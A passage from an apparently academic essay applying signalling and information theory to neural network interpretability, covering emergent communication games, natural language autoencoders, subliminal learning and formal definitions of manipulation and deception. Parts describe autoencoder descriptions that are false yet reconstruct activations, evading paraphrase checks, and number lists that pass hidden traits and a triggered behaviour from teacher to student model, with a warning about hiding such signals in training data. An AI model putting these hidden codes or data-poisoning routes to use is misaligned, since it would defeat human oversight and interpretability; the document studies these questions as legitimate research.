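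Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer an answer to this problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, and argue that this choice should depend on what the explanation is for, especially prediction and generalisation. They report that a rotation was enough to find the algorithm for the matching-pairs task in a trained network. They add that interchange interventions can use only values that real inputs produce. That restriction is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem already includes it. Each swapped variable has a value that some input produces, but an unrestricted map can still convert the combination of values into an activation that no input produces.

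Testing whether a map generalises is a better safeguard, and it would have exposed the map that failed on new names. It also lets us reject some maps without assuming that only one description of a network is correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that different ways of dividing a network can serve different purposes, as long as they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

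Even a linear map can be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps connect features that have no causal relation in the model's normal processing, and so imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are less likely to do this, but they can miss variables that a model encodes in a more complicated way.

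### Causal influence and function

When an intervention has the expected effect and survives these controls, it shows that one part of the network responds to what another part writes. Unlike the information-theoretic account, the signalling account requires such a receiver. But a state can cause a response without being a signal. For example, playing recordings of a rattlesnake to ground squirrels could show that they use its click rate, but the click rate would still be a cue rather than a signal.

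The difference between a cue and a signal is harder to maintain inside a network. Once a later component uses what an earlier one happens to write, gradient descent starts to adjust the earlier component to suit the later one, so a cue can quickly become a signal. Intervening on the finished model does not show whether this happened. Researchers could look for it in checkpoints saved during training, by checking whether the earlier component changed after the later one began to depend on it and whether the change reduced the loss.

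An intervention also measures success on a task the researcher chose, which may differ from what training rewarded. Harding accepts this and describes her notion of representation as relative to a task. If a model gets worse at judging grammar after a researcher edits one of its internal states, this shows that the state is useful for judging grammar. On a teleosemantic theory, the state has that function only if its usefulness helps explain why training or the developers kept it.

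The choice of algorithm raises the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that handles the matching-pairs task correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. Intuitively, the network misrepresents that pair, but an algorithm with the exception built in would fit the network perfectly and imply that it made no mistake. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may be preferable because it predicts more, or because the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason is close to the signalling account, because it relies on what happens to the system when it gets things wrong.

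Interventions can show that a model uses a state without showing what the state represents, as with the styles in Van Koevering and Field's experiment. If removing a state linked to features of women's writing made a model's replies less plain, that would prove that the model uses the state, but the state could represent either a casual style or a female writer. Harding allows that there may be no fact of the matter in such cases. On the signalling account, the answer depends on why training preserved the response. To find out, researchers could train a second model on text in which men and women use the style equally often. If it learned the same response, the link with gender would not have been needed to produce it.

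## Experiments in which one network sends and another receives

When researchers build the sender and the receiver themselves, they know from the start which network sends, which receives and why training preserved the arrangement, so they can concentrate on what the signals mean. Inside a language model, they have to work all of this out. Most such experiments use networks that have never learned a human language, so any code the networks develop comes from the game they are trained to play. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) distinguishes two main versions of the game. In a discrimination game, the receiver picks out what the sender saw from among several candidates. In a reconstruction game, the receiver recreates it from the message alone.

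### Success without human concepts

In 2017 Lazaridou and colleagues had two networks play a discrimination game with photographs. Both networks received the same two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet, as lists of numbers from a vision network. The sender's input also indicated which picture was the target, and the sender chose one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver got this symbol and the pictures in random order, and had to pick the target. Both networks got a reward of 1 if it succeeded. In a harder version, the receiver got pictures of a different beaver and a different bayonet, which was meant to make the symbols stand for kinds of things rather than details of one photograph.

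Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games with 463 kinds of things and a vocabulary of 100 symbols, starting from 100 different sets of random weights. In the easier game, 96 of the 100 pairs of agents learned to communicate. Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar every two photographs were in the original vectors, in the sender's vectors and in the receiver's, and correlated the three sets of similarities. In the successful pairs, the sender's similarities correlated almost perfectly with the receiver's (0.98), but both correlated only weakly with the input's (0.33), which Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected them to match. In the four pairs that failed, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with the input's (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

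On average, photographs of the same kind of thing were less alike in the agents' vectors than in the input. If the agents had drifted from the input simply because the game never required them to tell one dog from another, such photographs should have become more alike. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

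Next, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random numbers. Agents that had learned the easier game on photographs still picked the target 95% of the time, and those that had learned the harder one 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. For more than 99% of the random pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents compare the two inputs on some low-level property rather than naming what each one shows. A symbol may mean something like "the one with more of" some property that has no name in English.

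The test with random numbers shows that the code can work without concepts, but not that it is unrelated to them when the inputs are photographs. In the harder game, the sender and receiver saw different photographs. Only 19 of the 100 pairs learned it, but the best pair succeeded 83% of the time on new photographs. The property they compared must therefore vary to some extent with the kind of thing in the picture.

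On the signalling account, the symbols still have content because sender and receiver both benefit from using them, though that content isn't a human concept. The experiment also supports Landau and Keren's argument that agreement between two models cannot determine what their activations are about, since these agents came to agree with each other while both moved away from the similarities people see between objects.

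### Messages that nobody uses

A working code requires informative messages and a receiver that responds to them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour. Most of the measures they found in earlier research tested only for positive signalling.

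In their own experiment, two networks were given both networks' payoffs for every combination of acts, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed at random in every round, and the networks' interests only partly overlapped. In the smallest game, which had two acts and four possible messages, one network clearly learned to announce its next act. The mutual information between a network's message and its own next act was 0.202.

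Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The messages the agents sent could no longer influence anyone, but the mutual information between what the agents sent and what they did was still 0.198. Lowe and colleagues also changed the messages between the original agents, which made almost no difference to what the receiver did in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of those with eight acts.

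The messages were informative because each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its act and its message. These layers learned to separate situations that call for different acts, so the message tended to vary with the act. This happened even when the part of the network that produced messages kept its random starting weights (0.171). The figure fell to 0.028 when separate networks chose acts and messages. The receivers had little to gain from the messages, because the payoffs alone predicted the other player's act about as well as the payoffs and the message together.

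Each of these messages represents the sender's next action on the information-theoretic account, but means nothing on the signalling account, because no receiver responds to it and its effect does not explain why it exists. Information about the gender of a sign-off name may be the same kind of by-product in a language model, whose layers also serve many purposes at once.

Mutual information can also fail to detect that a receiver uses the message. Suppose one player truthfully announces its act, and the best reply is to copy that act in half the games and to do the opposite in the other half. A receiver that always gives the best reply depends completely on the message. But across all the games, each reply follows each message equally often, so the mutual information between message and reply is 0. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message while keeping the rest of the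 game fixed.

### Language models that exchange numbers

Language models have already learned a language before they play such games. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models could use a channel that excludes words. They had two copies of the same model play games in which each player either cooperates or does not, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and the prompt told each copy to be cooperative or selfish. In some games, the prompt asked each player to send the other a message made of ten numbers. In others, it asked only for ten random numbers, or a program supplied random numbers. Both players saw all the numbers before they acted.

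When the prompt asked for a message, the models reused a few numbers, mostly taken from the payoffs. In single-round games, a model's five most frequent numbers made up 65 to 100% of what it sent. In the game Snowdrift, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and a player who leaves the work to the other gets 5. In the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o, the cooperative player sent a row of 3s and the selfish one sent a row of 5s.

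To test for listening, Buscemi and colleagues measured the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's action. They did this for each combination of model, game and personalities with enough variation. In single-round games, they found a significant dependence in 21 of 60 combinations when the models sent the messages, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from the program. Chance alone would produce about three in either group.

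Buscemi and colleagues also found this dependence in 23 of 57 combinations when the models had produced random numbers on request, so it doesn't require an instruction to communicate. They don't claim that the models share a code. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, the cooperative GPT-4o cooperated in nine games and defected in nine others after the same exchange of 4s and 3s. The player who writes first may also be responding to its own numbers, because the other player sees them before writing. The models' weights were fixed and each game had a single round, so nothing could have reinforced a new code, and any effect of the numbers must come from what the models had learned earlier.

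Language models can develop a shared code when they play a game repeatedly with a common aim. Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, gave two copies of Llama-3 70B a vocabulary of invented words, such as "watopo", for groups of coloured shapes. The copies took turns naming a group so that the other could pick it out from among four others, and each new word replaced the old one in the vocabulary. The starting words had no internal structure, but after several rounds similar groups had more similar words, and the copies communicated successfully. Passing the vocabulary on to new pairs made it easier to learn, but could also make it degenerate in ways that human vocabularies do not.

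### Natural language autoencoders

The sender and receiver in a reconstruction game can be treated as one network, which Boldt and Mortensen describe as an autoencoder with a message in the middle. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has this structure, but it reconstructs a language model's activations, and its messages are ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic so that people could read what an activation contains (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

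The sender, called the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. Researchers insert an activation into its prompt where the embedding of a token would normally go, and the copy writes a description. The receiver, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description and produces an activation of its own. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error:

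$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

The two networks share this loss, so they have the common interest that Lewis assumed.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They record the model's activation at the end of snippets of text and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each snippet. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

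After that, training no longer uses the summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor predicts the activations from them. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that led to small errors more probable, and the reconstructor's weights are also updated to reduce the errors. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from where it started, but the loss does not require descriptions to be readable or true.

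Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the pair's error were 0.15, the fraction would be 0.7. It was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 after training. This is a distortion measure, in the terms of rate-distortion theory, and the choice of measure matters. Squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that later layers depend on.

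To find out whether the descriptions have anything to do with the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model had written the next one, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta$, between the two results. Then they added it to the model's activation at the line break:

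$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd answers more often than it did when they added a random vector.

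Both experiments test the receiver more directly than the sender. If the reconstructor has learned which activations go with text about mice, the edit might have produced a mouse even if the original description had been wrong about the rabbit.

Many descriptions are wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average.

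### Descriptions that work although they are false

The loss does not measure whether the descriptions are true, so their accuracy might depend on the warm start. In August 2026, researchers tested this in a replication on Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one verbalizer and reconstructor in the usual way. For another pair, they asked Claude to identify the features of a text that would help predict the next token, and then to write something related to those features but false. For example, given a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

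After training, the researchers took 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim in the descriptions was true of the text.

| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after training | Plausible claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The pair that started from false descriptions eventually produced reconstructions nearly as good as the ordinary pair's, but hardly anything its verbalizer wrote was true. Even the ordinary pair's descriptions became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

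Training did remove text that carried no information. In a third version, the researchers ended every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation provides no information about any of them and takes up space in a description of limited length. False claims can remain because they differ from one activation to the next, and a reconstructor that learns the pattern can use them.

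Like the couple in the umbrella game, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could settle on more than one code. Truthful English would work, but so would a code that pairs particular falsehoods with particular activations. As in Skyrms's models, the starting point largely determines which code they reach. The penalty for drifting from the warm start may strengthen this effect.

A description can therefore have one content in English and another in the code the two networks share. Suppose a trained verbalizer responded to the textile passage with the claim about Portuguese villages. The claim would be false in English, but in the networks' code it might identify an activation produced by a text about Latin American crafts, and the reconstructor would recover that activation correctly. A human reader resembles the receiver who doesn't know that the code is inverted. The networks' shared reward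 doesn't depend on what the reader concludes, so training doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor doesn't rely on particular words or on their order. But these changes preserve false statements, so a code that used false statements in a regular way would go undetected.

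The replication's results may have less troubling explanations. Claude usually quoted the final word of the text correctly even when everything else in the description was false, and an activation depends heavily on the latest token. A pair trained only on the last paragraph of each ordinary description, which concerns the end of the text, reached 0.67. A few true statements may therefore account for most of the reconstruction. The false descriptions were also about roughly the right subject, so the experiment didn't test an arbitrary code.

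The replication's results come from one small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. According to the replication, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is right about themes 64% of the time and about details 24% of the time, even though its variance explained is only 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The replication does establish that a good reconstruction score is not evidence that the description is true.

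### Subliminal learning

If false descriptions help the reconstructor, it is because they differ in regular ways that a human reader would not notice. Text that one language model writes and another learns from may also differ in such ways. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" model through data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

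Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used a prompt to tell the teacher that it loved wolves, for example, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the wolf prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After it was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, the figure rose to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt, and to 97.9% when the prompt in both training and testing said that the model was ChatGPT. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer.

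Cloud and colleagues found that the starting point of the two models mattered. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, then under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher (summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

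A simplified case shows why. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each output on the number lists responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J\delta$. If the student starts from the same weights and learns to match these outputs by reducing the squared error, it first moves in the direction $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

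$$\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher.

A simple network with two weights might predict numbers from their sum and prefer wolves according to the second weight alone. Teaching it to prefer wolves raises the second weight, and therefore the sum, by 1. A student trained only to copy the number predictions raises both weights by 0.5, since both affect the sum equally. It therefore acquires half of the preference without any training on wolves. But if the student's preference for wolves depended on the difference between its two weights, the same training would leave that preference unchanged. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so a student that starts from different weights than its teacher can likewise fail to acquire the preference.

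The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. Tang and colleagues tested whether it is necessary, using families of small models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the training data separately. They compared each student with control students trained on an ordinary model's numbers, and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column gives the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

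| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The results in all five rows are well above chance, so transfer does not require a shared start, but it is usually far stronger with one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of continuing lists of numbers. Those answers can contain more hints that any reader could pick up.

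### What the numbers pass on

Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making one more probable unavoidably makes unrelated ones more probable too. Learning to write certain numbers more often could then also make a model more likely to write "wolf". Schrodi and colleagues found, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), that transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the student's training mostly removes the effect.

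Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of the numbers can be enough for transfer. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists had none of the teacher's patterns from one number to the next, but they kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in three versions of the Pythia model. In OLMo models they kept only 5 to 36%. Cloud and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues had found that similar changes removed most of the effect, but they used models that had been further trained as chatbots.

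Blank and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations has nearly the same effect as its prompt, and that the student learns a similar vector. This explanation works less well for skills. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters and trained a student on its answers to ordinary questions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The best single vector they could find raised it only to 48.8%.

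One teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on lists of numbers from that teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. The lists can therefore transmit a behavior along with the condition that triggers it.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition to them:

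$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition $BA$ can use, and $\alpha$ sets its size. With wolves and Qwen's default prompt, the student scored 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The effect also depended on using the same prompt in training and testing. The rank-32 student scored only 12.9% when they tested it without the system prompt. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

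The effect is also not always specific to the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that related colours also became more likely, sometimes by more than the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that most experiments use a teacher that likes something, so they cannot distinguish a student that acquires the preference from one that only mentions the thing more often.

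### Information, signal or neither

On the information-theoretic account, the numbers carry information about the teacher's trait. If a wolf-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher write numbers with different frequencies, an observer with enough examples could tell the teachers apart. But this information is the same whichever student trains on the numbers, while how much of the trait transfers varies greatly between students. Usable information can differ between readers, but it measures how well a reader could identify the trait, and the student doesn't have to identify the teacher's love of wolves to come to prefer them itself.

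On the signalling account, the numbers are not a signal about wolves, because nothing rewards the teacher for passing on its preference. Training rewards the student for predicting the teacher's next number, and the student acquires the preference as a by-product. Any functional content the numbers have is about how the teacher continues a list. The numbers are hardly a cue about wolves either, because the student does not use them to find out anything about wolves.

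Lowe and colleagues' agents sent informative messages that had almost no effect on the receiver. In subliminal learning, the teacher's numbers are informative and have a large effect on the student, but neither is the result of a practice of using numbers to communicate the trait. That would change if someone selected teachers or data for their ability to pass on a trait. Nief and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use subliminal learning to hide behavioural signals in training data. In that case, the numbers would be there partly because of their effect on the student, and the person who chose them would be the sender.

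## Theory: how each account defines bias, control and manipulation

The statistics of a list of numbers do not show whether somebody chose the list for its effect on a student model. Even a signal with only two values can have the same statistics whether it results from a fault, outside interference or someone's wish to mislead.

Suppose that a shop's products are good or bad with equal probability, and that each carries the label "good" or "bad". Every good product carries the label "good", and so do half of the bad ones. A buyer who sees "bad" can be certain, while one who sees "good" should believe that the product is good with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. "Good" appears on 75% of the products, so the label carries

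$$1 - 0.75 \times 0.918 = 0.311 \text{ bits}$$

about the product.

### Three ways to produce the same labels

In the first version, an inspector writes the labels. He shares the buyer's gains and losses, but his instrument misses half the defects. This is bias, a systematic skew that isn't explained by anyone benefiting from it.

In the second version, the instrument works, but an outsider has access to the labelling machine. The outsider changes a random half of the "bad" labels to "good" to find out whether buyers read them. This is control because the outsider determines what happens by setting a state inside the system.

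In the third version, a seller who knows which products are bad writes the labels and earns 1 for each sale. This is manipulation because he uses misleading signals to change the buyer's behaviour in a way that benefits him and harms the buyer. He tells the truth about half of the bad products only because an inspector could trace their defects to him, and the fine would exceed his commission.

Mutual information is the same in all three versions, and so is each label's content on Scarantino's measure, where "good" gives 0.42 bits of support to the product being good and 0.58 bits against its being bad. Functional content is also the same. If buyers would buy nothing without labels, the practice persists because of the good products, so "good" means that the product is good and is false on every bad product that carries it.

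A defender of the information-theoretic account could measure more variables. The labels have an entropy of 0.811 bits, of which the product accounts for 0.311. The other 0.5 bits come from the instrument's misses, the outsider's changes or the traceability of the defects. Someone who recorded the outsider's changes could therefore detect control statistically. But a record of what caused the false labels would not show whether anyone gained from them, because gains depend on payoffs.

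Suppose the buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one and gets 0 if she refuses. She buys every product labeled "good", so she averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. With honest labels she would average 0.5, and without labels she would average 0 whether she bought everything or nothing.

| | Bias | Control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the false labels | The inspector's instrument | The outsider | The seller |
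| Information about the product | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Buyer's average payoff | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| That party's average payoff | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same with honest labels | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Honest labels would help the inspector, make no difference to the outsider and hurt the seller. Control can overlap with manipulation, because control depends on who set the label and manipulation depends on who gains from it. If the outsider owned the shop, the outsider's changes to the labels would be both. Control can also be helpful, for example if the outsider corrected a faulty instrument.

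### Payoffs and the value of information

The number of bits does not determine what the labels are worth to the buyer. If she lost 2 on a bad product instead of 1, she would average 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 0 with the same 0.311 bits, no more than if she never bought.

The seller's labels in that case are his best strategy in a model economists call Bayesian persuasion. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as one in which the sender commits to a rule for sending signals before he sees the state, and the receiver knows the rule. This commitment takes the place of the fine. A buyer who stands to lose 2 is just willing to buy when a product is good with probability 2/3. The seller therefore calls bad products "good" half the time, which is as often as he can without pushing that probability below 2/3.

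Dütting and colleagues add a second kind of influence, called framing. A slogan that is the same for every product has no mutual information with the product, but it can change buyers' prior beliefs. Suppose the products have no labels and the slogan convinces the buyer that four in five are good. She then buys everything, and if she loses 2 on each bad product, she loses 0.5 on average. The slogan has changed her behaviour in a way that benefits the seller and harms her.

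The amount of information passed is still some evidence of whether sender and receiver share interests. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) simulated evolving senders and receivers and found that common interest strongly predicted how much information passed between them. In rare cases, though, substantial information passed with almost no common interest. In the shop example, the seller shares the buyer's interests only when the product is good, yet an inspector with the same interests as the buyer provides no more information than the seller does.

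### When a false label counts as deception

Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of another state. He calls misinformation deception if the sender uses it systematically and it benefits the sender and harms the receiver. He measures benefit and harm by comparing each party's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the state.

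When a bad product carries the label "good", the probability that it is bad falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the label is misinformation in all three versions. If the buyer knew the truth, she would refuse the product, and both she and the seller would get 0. Instead she gets −1 and the seller gets 1, so his label is deceptive. The inspector loses 1 along with the buyer, and the outsider gains nothing, so neither is a deceiver under Skyrms's definition.

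In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis accept that deception is a misleading signal from which the sender benefits, but they reject Skyrms's definitions of both "misleading" and "benefits". Their first objection is that Skyrms counts true but vague signals, such as the monkeys' call for "an eagle or a leopard", as misinformation because they raise the probability of a false state. They argue that such a signal only rules out other false states, which brings the receiver closer to the truth. This problem arises only with three or more states.

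Skyrms's test also gives odd results when evidence arrives in steps. Suppose three states start out equally likely and the first is the actual one. Evidence that changes their probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20% counts as misleading because the second state became more probable. Further evidence that changes them to 50%, 25% and 25% counts as misleading because the third state became more probable. Yet together, the two pieces of evidence raise the probability of the actual state and lower that of both others. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. They leave open which measure of accuracy to use, but with two states any measure gives the same result, so the false "good" still misleads.

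One problem with the proposal is that the *Photuris* firefly's imitation of another genus's mating flash seems not to count as misleading. Once males have adapted to the imitation, the flash rules out only the possibility that no female of either kind is nearby. It raises the probability of a *Photuris* female, so on this proposal it is not misleading when she sends it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same question about any false signal that receivers have learned to expect. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that the firefly is merely sneaky. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of propositional content on which mimicry does mislead the receiver. The shop example avoids this problem because the label "good" lowers the probability of a bad product even for a buyer who knows exactly how often the seller lies.

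Fallis and Lewis's second objection is that Skyrms's test for benefit counts accidental benefits. In a shop version of their example, the buyer can also rent. For a bad product, the seller earns 12 from a rental, 4 from a sale and nothing from a refusal. He calls it "good" three-eighths of the time, which leads to a sale, and "bad" three-eighths of the time, which leads to a refusal. The rest of the time he uses an uninformative label, which leads to a rental. Calling it "good" earns him 4, more than he would get if the buyer knew the truth, so it passes Skyrms's test. But 4 is less than the 4.5 he averages on bad products, so learning or selection would make the false label rarer. Fallis and Lewis argue that the benefit must explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. It does in the original shop, where the seller has reason to keep calling a product with an untraceable defect "good"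 because that earns him 1 and the truth earns him 0.

They also drop the requirement that the receiver suffer, because white lies are deceptive and the receiver's loss does not explain why a sender misleads. Manipulation, unlike deception, does include a loss to the receiver, but that loss depends on the baseline. The buyer loses 0.25 compared with honest labels but gains 0.25 compared with no labels, so a manipulated buyer can be right to keep reading the labels.

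### Exaggeration that a receiver can correct

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) defines deception by comparing what the receiver comes to believe with what the sender believes. This definition also separates the inspector from the seller. When the instrument misses a defect, the buyer and an inspector who knows the instrument's reliability both believe that the product is good with probability 2/3, while the seller knows that it is bad.

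Bertomeu and Cheynel use "lying" for a statement that differs from what the shared language prescribes. A seller who adds ten points to every product's rating is lying in this sense, but buyers who know he does this can subtract ten, so he deceives nobody. If he instead labels bad products "good", buyers can't correct for it in the same way, because they can't tell those products from good ones.

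In their model, the sender wants to raise the receiver's estimate of some quantity $\theta$ and pays separately for lying and for deceiving:

$$u = P(r) - \frac{c}{2}(r-s-x)^2 - \frac{e}{2}\big(P(r)-\mathbb E[\theta \mid s]\big)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the report, $P(r)$ is the receiver's estimate after reading it, and $s$ is what the sender has observed. The literally truthful report is $s+x$, where $x$ is noise due to the limits of language, such as the gap between a person's grades and ability. The constants $c$ and $e$ set the penalties for lying and deception. If the estimate rises by $\beta$ for each unit increase in the report, the average exaggeration in equilibrium is $\beta/c$, and the receiver subtracts it.

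A higher cost of lying reduces the exaggeration but makes the report less informative, because the sender stays closer to the literal wording and passes on more of its noise. A higher cost of deception has the opposite effects. As $c$ approaches zero, the exaggeration grows without limit while the report comes to reveal everything the sender knows, so a heavily skewed report can still be fully informative.

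### Whether a deceptive code can serve both parties

Martínez objects to calling a single signal manipulative, because sender and receiver care about the whole code that connects states to acts. He evaluates a code by two distortion measures, one for each party, where rate-distortion theory normally uses one. If $p$ is a party's payoff for an act in a state, and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest payoffs, the distortion is

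$$d = \frac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}.$$

If the buyer buys when she would break even on average, the results for the seller and the buyer in the shop are as follows.

| Labels on bad products | Seller's average distortion | Buyer's average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Always "bad" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half "bad", half "good" | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Always "good" | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing any of these codes with one that is better for one party makes the other party worse off. The code that mislabels half the bad products divides the disputed gains evenly, even though each of its false labels meets Skyrms's definition of deception.

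Martínez makes this argument with Skyrms's main example, in which the sender gains by hiding the difference between two of three states. The sender's best code has distortions of 0 for the sender and 0.133 for the receiver, while the receiver's best code has 0.533 for the sender and 0 for the receiver. At the midpoint between these codes, one of the signals can still lower the probability of the actual state from 1/3 to 0.3 to the sender's benefit. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation when the code is as fair as possible. He notes that receivers also have power because they can withhold acts the sender wants. For example, a buyer might refuse to buy anything until the labels improve.

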